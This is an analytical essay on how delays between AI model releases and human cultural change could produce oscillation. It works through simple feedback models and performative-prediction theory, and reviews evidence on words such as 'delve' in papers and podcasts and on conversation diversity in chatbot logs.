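One reason to keep old text in the corpus is that it dilutes short-lived changes. Suppose opinion jumps 8 points for six months and then returns to its earlier level. The jump moves the average by 0.4 points in a corpus spread evenly over ten years, and by 4 points in a corpus covering only the latest year. But old text also slows the model's response to lasting change. If opinion instead rises steadily by 2 points a year, the age of the text puts a model trained on the ten-year corpus 10 points behind, compared with 1 point for the one-year corpus.

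How often that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often opinion reverses. Of the 40 countries on the map, six had clearly reversed direction, four had barely moved and ten had moved steadily one way. The surveys weren't enough to classify the other 20. Old data do little harm in a country that returns to its earlier values, but they leave every new model years behind in a country that keeps moving the same way.

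Averaging over many years of text reduces the effect of a brief cultural swing on a model, while the data delay and the release interval only postpone it. The argument therefore supports training on a mixed corpus, but not releasing models slowly.

Lag can also hurt particular people, because a model fixed at training time may repeat gender roles and stereotypes that society has since rejected (*The Gold in Bias*, 2026). The errors also fall unevenly across countries. On World Values Survey questions where opinion had stayed stable, the models in ChronoCulture did equally well in Western countries and in the Middle East and North Africa, with both estimates accurate in just over 70% of cases. Where opinion had changed strongly, the figure was 35% in Western countries and 16% in both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia.

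A developer that wants a model to resist short-lived shifts in opinion can write down which positions it should keep, rather than rely on the age of its training data. People can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with the average age of a training corpus.

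## When does the delay produce oscillation?

The mismatch formula assumed that models have no influence on culture. In reality people react to models, so a delay in the loop could make both people and models overshoot, as well as leaving models out of date. Similarly, someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe tends to turn the tap too far because the water reaching them still reflects an earlier setting.

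### A two-line model

The equations below are only an illustration, with made-up numbers. They follow one trait, such as how often a phrase appears per million words. Let *c* be the frequency in people's own writing at the time of a release, and *m* the frequency in text from the new AI model. Each release copies current culture. Over the following interval *T*, people move part of the way towards a target that depends on what the AI model does:

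*m* = *c*

*c*(next) = ρ*c* + (1 − ρ)(*a* + *bm*)

Here *a* is the frequency people would settle at if the AI model never used the phrase, and *b* is the reaction strength. The share of old habits that survives the interval is ρ = e^(−λ*T*), which is about 37% if *T* equals one adjustment time (1/λ).

Nothing changes if people and the AI model are both at *a*/(1 − *b*). From any other starting point, each release multiplies the distance from this equilibrium by

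*g* = ρ + (1 − ρ)*b*

The first term comes from habits that persist, and the second comes from people's reaction to the AI model. The value of *g* determines whether the delay produces oscillation.

| Multiplier *g* | Distance from equilibrium | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Shrinks steadily | *b* between 0 and 1, or *b* negative and *T* short |
| Between −1 and 0 | Changes sign at each release and shrinks (damped alternation) | *b* negative and *T* longer |
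| Below −1 | Changes sign at each release and grows (growing alternation) | *b* below −1 and *T* long enough |
| Above 1 | Grows in one direction (runaway) | *b* above 1, whatever *T* is |

In a runaway, people use a phrase more than the AI model does, the next version copies them, and they respond by using it even more. A different release interval changes how fast this happens but can't prevent it.

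Alternation requires people to move away from what the AI model does. Suppose *b* is −1.5, so people eventually cut their own use by 1.5 per million words for each extra use per million words in the AI model's text. If *a* is 25, the equilibrium is 10 uses per million. The table shows what happens if people and the AI model both start at 14.

| *T*, in adjustment times | *g* | After 1 release | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
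|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 1 | −0.58 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 | −1.16 | 5.4 | 15.4 | 3.7 | 17.3 |

With this *b*, the multiplier simplifies to 2.5ρ − 1.5. It is negative when ρ is below 0.6, so alternation begins once *T* exceeds about 0.5 adjustment times. It falls below −1 when ρ is below 0.2, so the alternation grows once *T* exceeds about 1.6 adjustment times.

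More frequent releases therefore reduce the swings, because each version is replaced before people have finished reacting to it. At OpenAI's average interval of 67 days between releases, the swings would grow only if people's adjustment time were under six weeks. For a habit that stays in a base model for 20 months, they would grow even with an adjustment time of a year.

The swings can't keep growing, because after the fourth release in the bottom row people's target would be −0.9 uses per million, which is impossible. If the target stops at zero instead, the swings settle into a permanent alternation between about 2.5 and 18.7.

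The oscillation lasts only if *b* is below −1. As *T* gets longer, ρ approaches 0 and *g* approaches *b* without passing it, so if *b* is −0.8, the alternation always dies away. For it to last, people have to overcorrect by moving further from the equilibrium than the AI model did, in the opposite direction, so mild dislike of a chatbot's style is not enough. A new disturbance, such as a popular joke about a phrase, could restart a fading alternation, so a few swings in the data wouldn't prove that *b* is below −1.

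### When the training data are older

Each release in the two-line model copies culture as it is on release day, but real training data are months old. Suppose each release copies culture as it was at the previous release. With *b* at −1.5, each release multiplies the size of the swings by √(1.5(1 − ρ)). This exceeds 1 when ρ is below one third, so the swings grow once *T* exceeds about 1.1 adjustment times instead of 1.6. Near the point where they start to grow, a full cycle takes about four and a half releases instead of two.

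Leading models' data delay is now about twice their release interval, so it is more realistic to assume that each model copies the culture of two releases earlier. Under this assumption, the swings grow once the release interval *T* exceeds about 0.75 adjustment times, and a full cycle takes about seven releases, or 15 months at OpenAI's pace. Updating models continuously would remove the steps between versions but not the data delay.

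Old data make oscillation easier to trigger, but it can't last unless people react strongly enough. The next deviation from equilibrium is a weighted average of the current deviation and *b* times an older one. If *b* lies between −1 and 1, the next deviation is smaller than the larger of those two deviations, so the swings die out over successive releases, however old the data are.

### When does retraining converge?

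The limit on *b* is a simple case of a more general result from performative prediction, the field of Hardt's work on stable signals. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, considered a developer who repeatedly finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. They proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement by the Wasserstein distance, the same average distance between two distributions that ChronoCulture uses. The other two constants describe the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. γ is the least curvature the loss can have, so a high γ means that the loss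 rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.

If the data move by one unit, the best model moves by at most β/γ. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this product is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round.

If a developer predicts a single average and uses squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The two-line model fits this case when people react fully before every release (ρ = 0), with ε equal to the absolute value of *b*. The theorem then guarantees convergence when *b* is between −1 and 1, the same range as in Hardt's equation without a penalty.

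Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A developer who predicts 1 gets data showing 0, then retrains and predicts 0, which produces data showing 1, and the cycle repeats forever. People might produce a similar pattern if they all dropped a phrase as soon as chatbots used it too often. In another example, the loss has no curvature, so each new model jumps to an extreme. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 even if people barely react.

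The first example has no prediction that would come true once people had reacted to it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one published prediction will come true if the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. But retraining may not reach that prediction even when it exists. In the two-line model, there is an equilibrium of 10 uses per million at every release interval, yet when *b* is −1.5 and *T* is two adjustment times, each release moves people further from it.

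### Populations that respond gradually

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the latest model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let them depend on the previous data as well, as happens when loan applicants adapt to a bank's new rules starting from the finances they already have. Retraining then converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

In this version, ε limits how strongly the new data depend on both the old data and the model. If β and γ are equal, ε must be below 1/2, whereas the original theorem required only that it be below 1.

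Brown and colleagues give an example that diverges above this limit. The next outcome is 1 + ε × (old outcome) + ε × (model's prediction), so each round multiplies the change between successive models by 2ε. With ε at 0.6, the changes grow by 20% a round. The old response carries over and adds to the new one, so if the developer stopped updating the model, the outcome would eventually move by ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5, for each unit of change in the prediction. The long-run reaction strength is therefore above 1, but the changes grow without alternating in direction.

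Another of their examples has the same form as the culture line in the two-line model. In each round, a share δ of the data reflects people's reaction to the current model and the rest stays as it was, so δ corresponds to 1 − ρ. When *b* is −1.5, retraining converges as long as more than 20% of old behaviour survives each interval, so persistent habits help. The theorem doesn't establish this because it uses only the size of the reaction, not its direction, and so has to cover runaway as well as alternation. A loop that fails the theorem's condition therefore won't necessarily oscillate.

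Brown and colleagues also consider a population in which some groups respond to the current model and others to models from earlier rounds, perhaps because news reaches them late. Retraining still converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β. As with older training data in the two-line model, late responses don't reduce how strongly people can react while retraining still converges.

They tested this case in a simulation of loan applications with three groups of 18,357 people. One strategy retrained the model every round, and the other waited for all three groups to catch up before retraining. Waiting needed fewer retrainings when people reacted weakly or moderately, but it took more rounds in every setting tested. If people overcorrect, waiting can also prevent convergence. When *b* is −1.5, waiting for people to finish reacting gives a multiplier of −1.5, whereas retraining quickly could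 keep it above −1.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring rewards. Its example is a chatbot whose users gradually adapt to it. Retraining converges if the developer adds enough regularisation, here a penalty on strategies that concentrate on a few situations and actions. The amount needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ε), where ε now measures how much the environment depends on its own past.

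In their result, each retraining multiplies the bound on the remaining distance by (1 + ε)/2. Halving the bound takes about two and a half retrainings if ε is 0.5 and more than thirteen if it is 0.9. So a population with long-lasting habits may take many releases to settle even when the loop is stable. Regularisation also has a drawback, because the program is then trained for a slightly different goal from the one its developer set.

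None of these theorems directly covers large language models, because a neural network's loss doesn't have the minimum curvature they assume. They are more useful for identifying what matters, which is how much people change in response to a model and how much the next model changes in response to those people.

### Games with environmental feedback

Game theorists have studied a similar loop between people and a shared resource, such as a fishery. People can use the resource sparingly or heavily, and its condition affects which choice benefits them more. Two well-known models lead to different conclusions about whether it matters how fast people change their behavior relative to how fast the resource changes.

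In Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, restraint pays when the resource is depleted and overuse pays when it is plentiful. Let *x* be the share of people who show restraint and *n* the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (plentiful). Whichever behaviour pays better spreads, and the resource changes according to

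d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)(θ*x* − (1 − *x*))

where θ is how fast restraint restores the resource relative to how fast overuse depletes it. When the resource is depleted, restraint spreads and the resource recovers. Overuse then becomes profitable, and the resource declines again.

Whether this cycle lasts depends on four incentives. Two are the gains from being the first to switch to overuse when the resource is plentiful, and the first to switch to restraint when it is depleted. The other two are the gains from making the same switches after everyone else has. Weitz and colleagues prove that the cycle lasts if the product of the two gains from switching last is larger than the product of the two gains from switching first. The swings then widen, and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme. If the product of the gains from switching first is larger, the share of people who overuse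 the resource and the level of the resource both become steady.

In one example from Weitz and colleagues, the gains from following are 0.25 and 1.5, and the gains from leading are 0.5 and 0.25. The product of the gains is larger for following (0.375) than for leading (0.125), so the cycle lasts. In another example, the product is 1.5 for following and 2.85 for leading, and the swings die away. Weitz and colleagues varied the relative speed of people and the resource a hundredfold, which changed the timing in both examples but not whether the cycle lasted.

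Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, arrive at the same comparison between following and leading, but find that cycles also require the environment to change slowly enough. In their model of a pollutant that decays, the equation for the environment is

d*n*/d*t* = εα(*x* − *n*)

where α is the decay rate and ε is the speed of environmental change relative to changes in behaviour. They give an example with gains from following of 1 and 3 and gains from leading of 2 and 1. When ε is high, the system settles, and when it is low, a permanent cycle appears. Solving the equations near the equilibrium puts the dividing line at an ε of about 0.065.

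The two models differ because, in Tilman and colleagues' model, pollution would settle at a level matching people's behaviour if that behaviour stayed fixed. Deviations in the environment therefore shrink at a rate proportional to ε, while people following one another push the system away from equilibrium at a rate that doesn't depend on ε. In the example, the second rate is 0.065, so the equilibrium is stable if deviations in the environment shrink faster than this.

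In Weitz and colleagues' model, the environment changes only because of what people do. At the equilibrium, the effects of restraint and overuse cancel out, and a small deviation in the resource neither grows nor shrinks by itself. Making the environment change faster adds no damping, so it can't change the outcome.

Tilman and colleagues checked this explanation by modeling an environment whose parts tip from one state to the other at different levels of restraint. They found that speed affects whether cycles persist if those levels differ at all. If all the parts tip at the same level, the equations reduce to Weitz and colleagues' model, and speed has no effect on whether cycles persist.

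Slower environmental change can also eliminate cycles. Tilman and colleagues study a case in which nobody gains from being the first to overuse a plentiful resource. The system can cycle when the environment changes at intermediate speeds, but when it changes very slowly, the cycles disappear and everyone ends up showing restraint.

Other models add to the evidence that fast feedback is stabilising. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (Wang and Fu, 2020) models group projects in which the organiser adjusts the rewards for contributors. Cooperation settles at a steady level only if the organiser adjusts them quickly enough. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) simulates places that each have their own resources, and reports that updating those resources fast enough turns oscillation into equilibrium.

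Random behaviour can also determine what kind of cycle appears. In *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) let people in Weitz and colleagues' model switch strategy at random. A small amount of switching can replace the ever-widening swings with a stable cycle of fixed size, and enough switching eliminates the cycle.

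Retraining resembles the environment in Tilman and colleagues' model more closely than the one in Weitz and colleagues' model. In Tilman and colleagues' equation, *n* moves towards *x*, much as retraining moves an AI model's weights towards current culture, and ε corresponds to how quickly developers retrain. Slow updates make oscillation more likely in both their results and the two-line model.

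The instability has a different cause, however. Tilman and colleagues' cycles depend on people gaining more from a switch when others have already made it. In the simplest version of their fishing model, where following others brings no extra gain, cycles don't appear at any speed. The two-line model leaves this effect out. If dropping a phrase becomes more attractive as other people drop it, people's habits could cycle for a reason that *b* doesn't capture.

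### Why might people or developers overcorrect?

Negative reactions are common in other kinds of prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecast of light traffic on a road can turn out wrong because it attracts drivers. With AI-generated text, the most likely cause of a negative *b* is that people don't want to sound like a machine. A student who thinks teachers associate "delve" with chatbots may stop using the word, even if they have always used it.

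But *b* falls below −1 only if this avoidance outweighs all the copying. Suppose 60% of people copy the AI model with a reaction strength of 0.5, and the other 40% avoid its habits with a strength of −1.5. The overall *b* is then −0.3, so any alternation fades quickly.

People also can't cut back on a word by more than they used it before. If they used it twice per million words before chatbots appeared, and chatbots use it 20 times per million, people's use can fall by at most two per million. Their average reaction to the chatbots is then no stronger than −2/20, or −0.1. Overcorrection is more plausible for habits that were already common, such as a punctuation mark or a standard way of opening an email.

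Developers can overcorrect as well. In the two-line model, they copy culture, but in practice they may train out a habit that people mock. Let *d* be how far the next AI model moves for each unit of change in people's behaviour. The multiplier becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)*bd*, so the two reactions affect it only through their product.

Suppose people copy 40% of any change in the AI model (*b* = 0.4). Suppose also that readers complain as a phrase spreads, and the developer cuts the model's use of it by three for every extra use in people's writing (*d* = −3). The product of *b* and *d* is −1.2, so the alternation can grow, but only if *T* exceeds about 2.4 adjustment times. If the developer cuts by one for each extra use, the product is −0.4 and the alternation fades.

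Neither side has to overcorrect by itself for this to happen. People with a reaction strength of −0.8 and a developer who exaggerates each cultural change by half would also reach −1.2. But a developer, unlike the public, can test a new version before release and partly restore a habit that has disappeared so completely that the writing seems odd. This should make extreme overcorrection less likely, at least for habits that the developer measures.

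### What would blur a cycle?

The two-line model has one developer, whose new version replaces the old one everywhere at once. Now suppose two equally popular developers each release at interval *T*, half an interval apart. Let *r* = e^(−λ*T*/2) be the share of old habits that survives half an interval. At each release, one AI model copies current culture while the other still reflects culture from half an interval earlier:

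*c*(next) = *rc* + (1 − *r*)(*a* + *b*(*c* + *c*(previous))/2)

When *b* is negative, the swings grow only if |*b*|(1 − *r*) exceeds 2. If *b* is −1.5, they can't grow at any release interval. If one AI model copies a high point in the phrase's popularity and the other copies a low point, their effects on people partly cancel. This cancellation disappears if both developers release on the same day, because the two releases then act as one. Clusters of releases like the one in early September 2026 would therefore reduce the damping.

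Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite results showing that several developers who retrain at the same time can reach a stable state, but only under certain conditions on their losses and on how people respond to their models. If all the developers try at once to remove the same mocked habit, their reactions reinforce each other.

Customers who stay on old versions and training corpora that mix old text with new both have an effect similar to adding a second developer. If a developer trains on equal amounts of current text and text from one release earlier, the same calculation applies with ρ in place of *r*, and a *b* of −1.5 no longer produces growing swings.

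Mixing text from more releases helps further. When people react fully between releases, a corpus made of equal amounts of text from *N* successive releases raises the limit on the size of a negative *b* from 1 to *N*. Mixing old text with newer text averages the highs and lows, whereas training only on old text lowers the interval at which swings start to grow. In simulations by Rank and colleagues, a method that combined data from several deployments converged significantly faster than methods that used only the latest one. The drawback is that old text adds lag.

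Mixing also makes any remaining cycle harder to detect. If people use models with different release dates, some may be dropping a phrase while others are taking it up, and the average across all writing may hardly change. Fashions can also rise and fall without AI. To tell whether AI caused a cycle, researchers would have to compare changes in people's writing with the release dates of the models those people used.

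## Do writing, speech and conversation change in step with model releases?

How people react to models determines whether the loop between them oscillates, and researchers can only find this out by measuring it. The best evidence concerns "delve" and a few dozen other words that early versions of ChatGPT used far more often than people did. Researchers have counted these words in scientific papers and podcasts and compared the counts with the dates when models changed. They know less about how model releases affect what people ask chatbots or believe.

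### Marked words in scientific papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two years some words had become many times more common in research papers. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 of these words in six publication databases. The share of papers in Scopus with "delve" or a variant of it in the title, abstract or keywords grew almost 17-fold between 2022 and 2024.

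The words also began to appear together. In the full texts of biomedical papers, the correlation between the use of "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. One would expect this if models were writing or editing whole passages, since a person who picks up one fashionable word needn't pick up the others. However, Kousha and Thelwall warn that their counts can't separate text that a model wrote or edited from text by people who have adopted the style.

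Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked monthly word use in 1.29 million abstracts posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, often before a journal publishes them. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and then declined. Words such as "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" began to fall in April, just after two widely read papers had identified them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising until the data ended.

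*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) followed 80 terms for a year longer, in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The table shows the percentage of articles that contain each word at least once.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| showcasing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
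| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| pivotal | 5.2 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| underscore | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 21.0 |
| enhance | 28.1 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, compared with four in 2024. A few of the 30, such as "thus" and "moreover", had been declining since before ChatGPT. Even after its fall, "delve" appeared in more than four times as many articles as in 2021. These figures are too coarse to match a turning point with a particular model release, because they are yearly and go by publication date, which is months after the articles were written.

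### Did writers drop the words, or did the models?

Writers may have removed words that had become embarrassing, or newer models may have stopped supplying them.

Geng and Trotta favour the first explanation because the decline began a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A decline caused by new models should have started later. They suggest that "significant" escaped the decline because it was already too common to make readers suspect a chatbot, and because few people had read the paper that identified it. That paper had 11 citations, against 87 and 58 for the two that identified the declining words. Authors can also avoid words associated with chatbots while still using one. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four such words while revising abstracts, it used them less but didn't stop completely.

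GPT-4o was not the first model to use "delve" less, which weakens the timing argument. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had several OpenAI models revise the same set of abstracts, then compared the odds of "delve" appearing in the revised versions with the odds in the originals.

| Model | Odds of "delve", relative to the human originals |
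|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 380 to 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 100 to 1 |
| GPT-4o | about 40 to 1 |
| GPT-5 | about 0.7 to 1 |

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so its models could have started producing "delve" less often before April 2024. Most of that reduction would have been in text generated for paying customers, though, because free users stayed on GPT-3.5 until May.

Later evidence suggests that models play a larger part in these changes. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic to revise 2,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT, and to write titles for them. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate". The researchers then extended each word's 2015–2021 trend and compared it with the word's actual use in later papers. "Together" first became much rarer in real abstracts and then rapidly more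 common, probably because older models tend to avoid the word and newer ones tend to use it. Embarrassment is unlikely to explain the fall, because hardly anyone thinks of "together" as an AI word. "Via" and "beyond", which newer models often put in titles, rose clearly above their trends only from 2025.

The method used by Geng and colleagues shows how a new version can change the written record while authors' own habits stay the same. Let η be the share of text that comes from a model, and let *k* be how many times as often the model uses a word as people do. The word's frequency, relative to its old trend, is then

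*r* = (1 − η) + η*k*

Suppose a fifth of all text comes from a model that uses a word three times as often as people do. The word's frequency will be 40% above its trend. If the developer then releases a version that uses the word half as often as people do, the frequency will fall to 10% below trend, even if people use the model as much as before and nobody avoids the word. Geng and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind, with many models and prompts, to 2,741 words. They estimate that the share of text in abstracts resembling GPT-3.5's output rose and then fell.

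Avoidance doesn't easily explain the rise of "underscore". Researchers had put it on published lists of AI words by 2024, yet the share of MDPI articles containing it nearly doubled in 2025. Perhaps authors remove a word only after it becomes a joke among the general public, as "delve" did. Or the models that authors used in 2025 may still have overused "underscore", which Thelwall and Kousha's counts can't test. Avoidance and changes in the models probably both contributed to the decline of "delve". The decline started early, which suggests avoidance, and by the time of GPT-5 the model no longer supplied the word.

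### How unusual is a rise and fall?

Words go in and out of fashion even without chatbots, so Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) tested in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* whether it had become more common for a word's use to rise and then fall. They sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and divided most of this period into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they picked the 100 words whose use in the second year was least expected given their use in the first. A language model sorted these words into topic words, such as "blockchain", and style words, such as "crucial".

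A word passed the test if it met all of these conditions:

- its highest quarterly frequency was at least 1.5 times its frequency in the first quarter;
- its final frequency was at least 5% below that peak;
- it changed direction no more than four times.

An average of 26.4 style words rose and fell in the window from October 2022 to September 2025, across five repeated samples. The average was below one in each of the eight earlier windows. The last window also had more fast-changing style words, but that accounts for little of the difference, because about 48% of these words rose and fell, compared with at most 4% in any earlier window. The number of topic words that rose and fell showed no such jump, at 9.2 in the last window and between 3.8 and 10.2 in the earlier ones.

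A drop of 5% is a lenient standard. Jagadeesan and colleagues report similar results when they required a drop of 20%.

In the one sample for which Jagadeesan and colleagues print the full word list, "significant", "additionally" and "enhance", which had seemed to escape the decline, all passed the test for it in the last window. "Additionally" and "enhance" had not passed in the window ending in September 2024, so they probably started declining later than "delve" did. A series of model updates would explain these staggered dates at least as well as a single wave of embarrassment among writers. Jagadeesan and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they name newer models as one candidate. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since "enhance" was still becoming more common in MDPI articles in 2025.

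*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* reports a related change in arXiv abstracts. From 2023, more new words entered the yearly lists of the most common words than in earlier years, while the total vocabulary kept growing. The result covers only two year-to-year changes after ChatGPT's release, so the pattern may not last.

None of this means that authors were using AI less. Jagadeesan and colleagues have a theoretical model in which a writer gives a share α of the work to an AI model and can then edit out whatever might give it away. The writer chooses α and the amount of editing to maximise

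quality − penalty if detected − γ(1 − α) − cost of editing

where γ is the extra cost of doing all the work by hand. Suppose a detector also flags some of the writer's own habits, such as long dashes. The writer now has to edit the text whoever wrote it. Editing removes the AI model's worst mannerisms, and its better arguments remain. For some writers, the threat of detection is then a reason to use AI *more*. A marked word can disappear from a field while models write a growing share of its papers.

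### Spoken English

A model can put a word into a paper without the author adopting it. People choose their own words in unscripted speech, so a change there is better evidence that they have adopted new language.

The 2026 version of the study by Yakura and colleagues covers English-language podcasts from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept only conversations and trained a classifier on the audio to remove those that sounded scripted, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. They chose the other words from those that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and left out near-synonyms. Their estimate of ChatGPT's effect is the gap in use between a word and its control after the release.

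The table gives this gap for "delve", measured by the share of episodes in which someone says it.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is the best supported of these results. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 63%, and none of 100 comparison words moved as far from its own control. "Delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts over the same months. The word spread most in the fields whose speakers had probably read the most AI-assisted text.

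Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common than their controls in the 18 months after its release, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 28 false release dates, each at least 18 months before the real one, the average change was close to zero. This makes it unlikely that the increase merely continued an existing trend in people's speech.

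"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls, while "delve" fell back. "Underscore" declined in science and technology podcasts while it was becoming much more common in research papers. Podcasters and MDPI's authors are mostly different people, but the contrast suggests that models themselves wrote many of the uses of "underscore" in the papers.

An experiment with 496 people shows how a chatbot's words could get into speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that researchers had secretly told to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The test took place in one session, so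 it shows that people pick words up quickly but not how long they keep them.

"Delve" peaked in podcasts around the middle of 2024. GPT-4o had just replaced GPT-3.5 for free users, and the public was learning to recognise the word, so the timing of the peak doesn't show whether people were copying the new model or avoiding the word. The size of the later fall is better evidence. GPT-4o still used "delve" far more than people do, so copying it should have brought speech back towards its old level but not below it. GPT-5 uses the word less than people do, but even if everyone had copied it completely, "delve" would have fallen only about 30% below its old level. The estimate for the sample from all categories is 35% below, though it is imprecise, with an interval from 7% to 57%. Still, people don't copy a chatbot completely, so some of them were probably avoiding the word.

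### Does one rise and fall amount to oscillation?

Use of "delve" rose above its old level and then fell below it. A fading oscillation would begin this way, but a fad that people turned against would produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't establish an oscillation. For that, use of the word would have to rise again because of the feedback loop between people and models. For instance, "delve" might lose its association with chatbots, people might start using it freely, later models might learn it from them, and people might then drop it again. The podcast data, which end in April 2026, show no second rise.

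The two-line model also assumes a fixed reaction strength, *b*, but with "delve", *b* changed from positive to negative. People first moved towards ChatGPT's usage, then away from it once the word was famous. Developers changed course as well, and GPT-5 used the word slightly less than people do. A reaction that reverses when a habit becomes recognisable could make each new habit boom and bust only once.

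The use of "together" in abstracts has also reversed direction, first falling and then rising. In this case the likely cause is a change in the models' word choice, and there is no sign that people were reacting against anything.

### What people ask chatbots about

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of model releases in conversations. They are concerned that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with an air of authority, and then relearn them from users who have become more confident, until a whole population is stuck with a false belief.

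One mathematical model has a single AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person combines private evidence with the adviser's opinion, which they give a weight of λ₂. The adviser gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁. Nobody accounts for their own opinion already being part of the adviser's, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. The group converges on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and on a confident error if it is above 1. With 100 people, this error occurs if both weights are just over 0.1. In the terms used for the two-line model, it is a runaway rather than an alternation.

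Qiu and colleagues ran their real-world test on WildChat-1M, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. The website switched to newer versions of these models on known dates. The researchers reasoned that if the loop narrows people's ideas, the diversity of what users write should begin to fall faster, or grow more slowly, at each switch.

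To measure diversity, they extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches and general ones near the trunk. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For any two concepts, let *n* be the size of the smallest branch that contains both, and let *M* be the size of the whole tree. The diversity of a set of messages is

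*D* = 1 − log(average of *M*/*n*) / log *M*

where the average is over random pairs of concepts. If all the concepts are unrelated, *D* is 1, and if they are all identical, *D* is 0.

The researchers then used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change of slope. In its simplest form, it fits

*D*(*t*) = *a* + *ct* + *k* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the date of the switch and *k* is the change in slope at that date. Most other influences on users, such as growing experience with chatbots, should change gradually and leave no kink at *t*₀.

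The data allowed this test at three switches. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three, and each result was statistically significant. How well it held up with other measures of diversity depended on the model:

- The switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 gave the strongest support.
- The switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 gave weak support. Only two of six measures showed a significant decline, and one pointed towards more diversity.

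A downward kink doesn't mean diversity was falling overall. Over the year, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference for subjects like these.

Changes in who was using the website could also be the cause, since a new version may attract new users or people who only want to try it out. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on the most active 1% of users, comparing each person with themselves. They adjusted for date, language, features of the conversations, how long the person had been using the site, and a gap of several months in the GPT-4 data. Diversity was lower on all six measures when a person had been through more version switches, but only two of these results were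 statistically significant. On the main measure, a result this strong would occur by chance 7% of the time.

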